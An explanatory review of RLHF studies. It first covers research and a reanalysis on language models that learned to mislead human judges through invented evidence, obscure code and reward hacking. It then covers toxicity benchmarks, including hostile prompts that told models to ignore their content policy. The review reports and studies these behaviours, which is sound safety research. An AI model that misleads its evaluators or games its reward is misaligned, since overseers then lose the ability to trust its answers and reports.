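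The final judges were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model they were judging. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

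| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues report a drop of 1.8 points, or fewer than five questions in 250, with the general reward model.

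These figures also show where the extra approval came from. Let *A* be the share of answers that judges approved, *E* the share they misjudged, *C* the share that were correct and *W* the share that were wrong but approved. Adding *A* and *E* counts each approved wrong answer twice and each correct answer once, so

$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta A + \Delta E - \Delta C)$$

where Δ is the change after RLHF. For the general reward model this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points. Wrong answers therefore account for practically all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. The same is true of programming, if correctness there stayed about level. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points while total approval rose by only 6, so judges must have approved fewer *correct* answers than before. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than tossing a coin.

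Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. The programming judges also spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's work. After RLHF, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, which led judges to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests, though it failed the first test the judge wrote.

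As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for actually being correct. Correctness rose, and the models misled judges much less. They concluded that their training code worked and that the flawed reward had caused the problem.

They also stressed that they had not designed any part of the setup to produce deception. Earlier experiments had used prompts, training examples or rewards meant to elicit it, but they wrote that theirs studied misleading behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", a claim the reanalysis disputes.

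### What the models could see

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll published their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, on 1 December 2025, and a version followed in ICLR Blogposts in April 2026. They had set out to extend the experiment to AI feedback, and began by running the original code on the reading task with the general reward model. This run reproduced the simulated part of the result, with the reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly.

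But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions. A model that gives the same letter regardless of the question will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, however good its arguments sound.

Fluri and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut the text given to the language model to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 accepts 4,096 tokens. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of training items and 86.4% of validation items. These judgments may contain errors, but GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full story more than 90%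 of the time.

These shares severely limit how accurate a model could be. A model that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57%, unless the wording of the questions or options gave something away. Wen and colleagues' model started at about 52%, so it could become much more persuasive but only slightly more accurate.

The reward models had even less information. Both received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific one was also trained on examples without the story. Neither could distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

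Fluri and colleagues write that Wen and colleagues' paper did not mention these restrictions, which is nearly right. An appendix in the paper lists the inputs used in training, and the reward model's inputs do not include the story. But the language model's listed inputs don't include it either, even though the code gave that model part of the story, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

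The run that rewarded correctness complicates the criticism a little. If Wen and colleagues used the same shortened stories in that run, the language model could still become somewhat more accurate despite the missing text. The missing text would then explain why any gain had to be small, but the lack of any gain would be due to the uninformed reward model.

### The rerun with full stories

To test whether missing information had produced the result, Fluri and colleagues made three changes:

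- They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that can read about 128,000 tokens, because the full stories would often not fit in Llama 2.
- They had the model reason before giving its answer, where the original had asked for the answer first. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt, which now marked whether each quotation really appeared in the story.

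They then ran the new setup again with the shortened stories, and again hid the story from the reward model.

| Run | Model | Story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama 2 | Shortened, hidden from reward model | About 52% before PPO, about 50% after |
| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1 | Shortened, hidden from reward model | Close to chance, with no fall |
| All three changes | Llama 3.1 | Full, shown to both | 49% before PPO, 72% after |

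The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so they are good evidence that access made a large difference. Training on a reward model built from general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points with access, but without it taught the model almost nothing about which answer was right.

The first two rows are harder to interpret because both the model and the prompts changed between them. The slight fall in accuracy disappeared, but the newer model, the reasoning step or the new reward prompt could have been responsible. A run of Llama 3.1 with the old prompts, or Llama 2 with the new ones, would have helped separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. Fluri and colleagues did neither, partly because each full-story run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They argue that the original result would be fragile under either explanation.

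The middle run is weaker evidence against the original claim than it looks. Fluri and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition the hacking had disappeared. But Wen and colleagues mainly found that judges approved more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still have learned to write more convincing arguments, and only a test with human judges could show whether it had.

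The 23-point gain may also be larger than a better-prepared model would show. A model that can read the whole story should beat guessing before any RLHF, but this one started at 49%, which Fluri and colleagues attribute mostly to limited work on their SFT stage. On their training curve, accuracy started at only 36%. Some answers ran out of space before reaching a final choice, so part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its answers.

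### How much of the original result survives

Fluri and colleagues reran one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the model that used the task-specific reward, though its reward model also lacked the story. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. This is plausible, since Wen and colleagues gave much the same account of how the effect would arise, but it is still an inference. In the ICLR version, Fluri and colleagues call the evidence from the rerun "only partial" but maintain that the flaws in the setup are enough to threaten the original paper's conclusions.

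Fluri and colleagues only inspected the programming task. The code limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens, which cut off part of the description in roughly a third of cases. A model could get more reward under the program limit by writing denser code, which would be harder for judges to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the team said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original paper. Its reward also had a realistic weakness, since the judges in the pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

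On both tasks, people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, and nothing in the rerun contradicts that finding. The dispute is over whether the usual kind of training would produce such models.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the December 2025 post that the ICLR version leaves out. They said they had designed the flaws in the reward models to imitate flawed supervision, but had never prompted, trained or rewarded the models to deceive people. They had withheld the story from the reward model because real judges with limited time cannot check a long article. They added that popular reinforcement learning software also shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do the same.

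The point about judges is partly persuasive. At 250 words a minute, a person could read only about a fifth of an average QuALITY passage in three minutes. But a hurried judge can still search the passage for a quotation or a name, and the reward model could not. The judges in Wen and colleagues' own study had the passage on screen, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

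The earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite also does not quite support their design, which kept judges from reading the story but gave them no verified evidence from it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judges could not read the story either, but a tool checked the models' quotations against it, and the judges relied only on those it confirmed. DeepMind likewise showed Sparrow's raters the web text behind its factual claims.

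Their defence of shortening the text is weaker. The practice may be common, but removing nine-tenths of a passage and then asking about the whole of it differs from trimming an occasional long input. The limit was also far below what Llama 2 could handle. Nor does the judges' not knowing the answer justify withholding it from the model. Someone who knows the truth can either tell it or say what will please, but this model could usually do only the second.

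In the reply, Wen and colleagues also called the work a "model organism", meaning a system built to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. The experiment is useful in that role because it shows that a reward model with too little information can lead to arguments that fool people who have more. It does not show how often standard RLHF has this effect. Wen and colleagues had claimed to study a standard pipeline, and their reply does not justify that claim for the reading task.

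The latest version of the paper dates from December 2024, and the ICLR 2025 publication record gives the same headline figures. Wen and colleagues do not appear to have issued a correction, and nobody seems to have repeated the human study with the full stories. Until someone does, the two studies together support the limited conclusion that whether preference training helps or harms accuracy can depend on what the judge and the model can see.

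### Missing information and weak judges

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble when a judge sees less than the model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed a judge who sees only part of what happened and rates it by guessing the rest. If the developer treats those ratings as fully informed, training maximises

$$G_{obs}(s) = E_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

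Here *s* is what happened and *O(s)* is the part the judge sees. *B* is the judge's belief about what might have happened, given *O(s)*, and *G* is the true value of an outcome.

Suppose an assistant installs software, and success is worth 5 and failure −5. A judge who sees an error message rates the attempt at −5. If the assistant hides the message and the judge believes there is an 80% chance of success, the rating rises by eight points to 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, even though the assistant hasn't fixed anything. Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy the judge rates highest is not truly the best, it must make results look better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both.

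They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence for the first of these, but the experiment matches their theory only loosely. The theory assumes that the model sees everything and only the judge has incomplete information, whereas in the reading task the model's information was incomplete too.

A judge with all the relevant text may still be unable to evaluate it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the full written solution, but not the private reasoning behind it. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is not a replication of the human study, because the judge was an AI model and the task had checkable answers.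 But it shows that reward can rise while accuracy falls even when no story is withheld from the judge.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to criticise its own solutions before the judge decided. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly. Accuracy also stayed high for much longer as training continued. But the criticism could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

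## Toxicity when the prompt, the language or the scoring tool changes

Outside tests confirm that OpenAI's 2023 chat models wrote far less toxic text than GPT-3 when given ordinary prompts. When told to write offensive text, the same models wrote more of it than GPT-3 had without such an instruction. Toxicity figures from different years are also hard to compare because many come from Perspective API, a classifier that Google kept retraining. Its scores for unchanged text fell sharply between 2020 and 2023.

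### Ordinary and hostile instructions

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside three sizes of GPT-3. They used about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that readily elicit toxic text, and about 1,200 non-toxic ones. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation and the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

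| Instructions | Model | Worst score, toxic openings | Any toxic (%), toxic openings | Worst score, non-toxic openings | Any toxic (%), non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 Ada | 0.85 | 100 | 0.43 | 30 |
| None | GPT-3 Curie | 0.85 | 100 | 0.41 | 26 |
| None | GPT-3 Davinci | 0.84 | 100 | 0.43 | 31 |
| Ordinary | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 32 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 31 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
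| Hostile | GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 98 | 0.76 | 99 |
| Hostile | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 100 | 0.91 | 100 |

Size made almost no difference to GPT-3's toxicity scores. Ada, with about 300 million parameters, scored nearly the same as Davinci, with 175 billion.

The ordinary instructions only called the model a helpful assistant and asked it to continue the text. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when asked to be respectful, so the later models show a larger gain that depends less on the prompt. Given the openings most likely to provoke toxic text, GPT-4 produced toxic text about as often as Davinci did when given harmless openings.

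The test cannot show how much of this gain came from RLHF, because Wang and colleagues had no versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without it. The chat models also refused to continue some of the toxic openings, and polite refusals score low on toxicity.

The results also differ from OpenAI's comparison of the two chat models, in which GPT-3.5 produced toxic text about nine times as often as GPT-4. Here the two models were level on toxic openings. GPT-4 did better on non-toxic ones, but its 0.3% and GPT-3.5's 1.2% are only about 4 and 14 of 1,200 openings. OpenAI may have used different prompts, a different version of GPT-3.5 or a different way of counting.

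The hostile instructions told the models to disregard OpenAI's content policy and encouraged offensive language. Both models produced toxic text for nearly every opening, including the harmless ones. GPT-3 received no hostile instructions, so its results are not directly comparable. But in 2022 OpenAI had asked both InstructGPT and GPT-3 for offensive text, and the request raised InstructGPT's toxicity much more than GPT-3's at the two larger sizes.

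Wang and colleagues then wrote 33 system prompts, the instructions that set a chat model's role and tone, to see which kinds led to toxic text. Some gave direct orders, some assigned the model an offensive character, and others disguised the request as a different task. GPT-4 was generally more toxic than GPT-3.5 under these prompts, and the researchers attributed this to GPT-4 following instructions more precisely.

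The result with hostile prompts limits the claim about toxicity but doesn't contradict the result with ordinary prompts. Post-training changed what the models wrote by default, which matters to someone who never wants to see abuse. But the models could still write abuse, and better instruction following made it easier to get them to do so. A benchmark that uses only ordinary prompts measures only the default behavior.

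### When the scoring tool changes

Perspective can give the same text different scores at different times because Google retrains the classifier to correct weaknesses and biases. Google does not announce every update or let users go back to an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old text, starting with RealToxicityPrompts.

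| | Scores published in 2020 | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings scored as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Openings scored as non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of openings | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the sentences' second halves | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring at least 0.75 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic openings fell by 46% on these counts, although the figure in the paper's text is 49%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

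Some of the changes look like improvements. Many of the openings that Perspective no longer scored as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", and some of the largest drops in score were for unfamiliar names and technical terms such as "Bitcoin". The largest increases seemed to involve slurs. Gehman and colleagues had cited evidence that such classifiers overrate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups. The newer scores may well be more accurate, then, but they are still on a different scale from the old ones.

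The changes were large enough to reorder a leaderboard. HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford researchers, covered 37 models at the time and kept each model's toxicity scores from the date it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of continuations scored as toxic, changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic). OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped from 31st place to 34th because other models' scores had improved.

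Rescoring the same outputs can also change the apparent effect of tuning. Measured toxicity fell from 8.6% to 8.3% for OpenAI's small Babbage model, and from 10.4% to 9.5% for text-babbage-001, the version tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model was more toxic both times, but the gap shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2.

Methods designed to reduce toxicity were affected too. UDDIA, which adjusts a model's word choices as it writes, had been published a few months earlier with an average worst-case score of 33.2%. The same text now scored 23.6%, a relative drop of 29%. That is slightly more than the 25% reduction in toxic outputs that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT under the respectful prompt, though the two measures differ. The UDDIA paper had taken its rivals' results from an older paper. When all the methods were rescored, UDDIA compared less favourably with most of those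 rivals than it had at publication.

Researchers can also mix two versions of the classifier in one experiment. Many keep the original labels that sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic, but score their own models' continuations with the current version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when the prompts are rescored too, especially on toxic prompts.

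Reclassifying the openings can make both groups look more toxic even if no continuation changes. Suppose the continuations of three "toxic" openings score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.57, and those of two "non-toxic" openings score 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.15. If the new classifier moves the third opening to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.65 and 0.23.

Comparisons within a single paper are mostly safe from this problem, as long as the researchers scored all the models at about the same time. Most of the comparisons between base, SFT and RLHF models in the earlier studies are of this kind. Comparisons across years are much less reliable. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues found that half of non-toxic openings led GPT-3 to at least one toxic continuation in 25, whereas in 2023 Wang and colleagues put the figure for the largest GPT-3 at 31%. Retraining the scoring tool would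 lower the figure, but the two teams also used different samples of openings and may have used different settings. Since retraining has mostly lowered scores, a laboratory that compares its new model's result with an old published one will tend to overstate its progress.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. Perspective is due to shut down at the end of December 2026, after which researchers will not be able to rescore outputs with it. According to Perspective API's notice, Google handled requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026, and it is not offering help with moving to another service. Researchers will still be able to score saved outputs with a different classifier. Its scores will not match Perspective's, but they will not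 drift if researchers can download the classifier and keep it unchanged. If a laboratory published only its scores, nobody will be able to check them against newer models.

### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. If preference training taught a model only to avoid particular English words, it would do little to reduce toxicity for someone writing in Hindi or Korean.

In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train multilingual models on pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one not, and then measured toxicity in 17 languages. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average chance of producing a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. English-only training can therefore reduce toxicity in other languages, probably because a multilingual model represents the same idea in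 partly the same way across languages. The training pairs differed specifically in toxicity, so the experiment does not show that training on English judgements of general helpfulness would have the same effect.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 models using 425,000 prompts taken from the web in 17 languages. Toxicity was higher in languages with less training data. It was also higher in larger models, unlike in the three GPT-3 models above. Instruction tuning and preference tuning both reduced toxicity, and the choice of preference-tuning method made no significant difference.

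Both studies relied on Perspective, which may not be equally accurate in every language, so a difference in toxicity scores between languages could partly reflect the classifier. The change in scores within one language before and after tuning is better evidence, because the classifier is applied to the same language both times.

### Prejudice that a toxicity score misses

A toxicity classifier does not flag a model for politely suggesting a lower-status job for one applicant than for another. Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study of dialect prejudice, later published in *Nature*, examined this kind of bias by varying the dialect of a text without mentioning the writer's race.

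Larger models expressed less negative views of African Americans when a prompt named them openly, but showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English. The gap between open and dialect prejudice was also wider in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, than in GPT-3, because only the open stereotypes had clearly decreased. The two have different base models, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

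Barnhart and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect with Llama 3, and there too preference training did not remove the dialect bias.

Judges who see one conversation at a time can rarely tell that a model treats two groups differently, as with Sparrow's stereotypes. A laboratory could therefore accurately report lower toxicity for a model whose decisions about people were as biased as before.

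### Toxicity as the reward

Several recent experiments replace human preferences with a toxicity classifier and train the model to lower the classifier's score. Toxicity falls consistently, even in very small models.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a model's hidden training goal from its outputs. They needed models with a known goal, so they used PPO with a KL penalty to train six models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts openings. The reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. Before training, about 12% to 26% of the models' continuations of a fixed set of high-risk openings were toxic. That share fell mostly in the first 20 to 40 passes of training and ended at 2% or less for most models. The Harvard team, by contrast, had found no reduction in toxicity in models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters trained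 on general preference data.

A lower toxicity score does not guarantee better text. The smallest model's score fell almost to zero early, but the model also moved unusually far from its starting point, and Bou and colleagues thought it might have shifted too much. Later, they inferred a reward from the trained models' outputs and used it to train Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. With a poor early estimate of the reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With better estimates, it wrote fluent text.

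A model can also learn the quirks of the classifier that rewards it, so measuring toxicity with a different classifier is a stronger test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, trained GPT-Neo, a public model with 2.7 billion parameters, using one hate-speech classifier for the reward and another to measure toxicity. They compared ordinary PPO with versions that skip training examples likely to push the model away from higher reward. With the best-performing targets, two of these versions ended with about a tenth of the toxicity of ordinary PPO. The one that chose examples separately for each layer reached the reward ordinary PPO had at step 80 about five times sooner.

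The separate judge was an odd choice because it comes from a toolkit for Danish and the continuations were in English. Hu and colleagues report that the gains also held with three other toxicity judges, which makes the result more convincing.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same GPT-Neo model with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Its method estimates how each training example will affect the model several rounds later and removes the harmful ones. It reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO, on average, and more than twice as fast as an earlier filtering method. The two GPT-Neo studies share an author and a base model, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. Both mainly compared ways of selecting training data, so their headline results show how to reduce toxicity faster, not how much RLHF reduces it.

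These experiments show that reinforcement learning can reduce toxicity when the reward measures toxicity. The original claim was that toxicity falls when people simply choose the answers they prefer. The KL-penalised objective makes the difference clear. If toxic answers all earn Δ less reward than other answers, and nothing else affects the reward, the best policy has

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

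where *p* is the share of toxic answers before training, *q* is the share afterwards and *β* is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose 20% of answers are toxic at first and *β* is 0.2. A classifier reward might score toxic answers a full point lower, which would cut the share to 0.2%. A reward model trained on general preferences might have learned a penalty of only 0.1, because few of its comparisons involved toxicity or because judges cared more about other qualities. The share would then fall only to 13%.

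Training on general preferences therefore reduces toxicity only to the extent that judges penalise it and the data include toxic replies for them to penalise. Few of Anthropic's public comparisons contained a highly toxic reply. Meta rewarded safety separately, so its near-zero ToxiGen scores are more comparable to the classifier experiments than to the original claim. Preference training can also increase toxicity if judges favour it. Ivison and colleagues suspected that visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to prefer more toxic answers. If a reward model learned to score such answers 0.1 higher, the same training would raise the toxic share from 20% to 29%.
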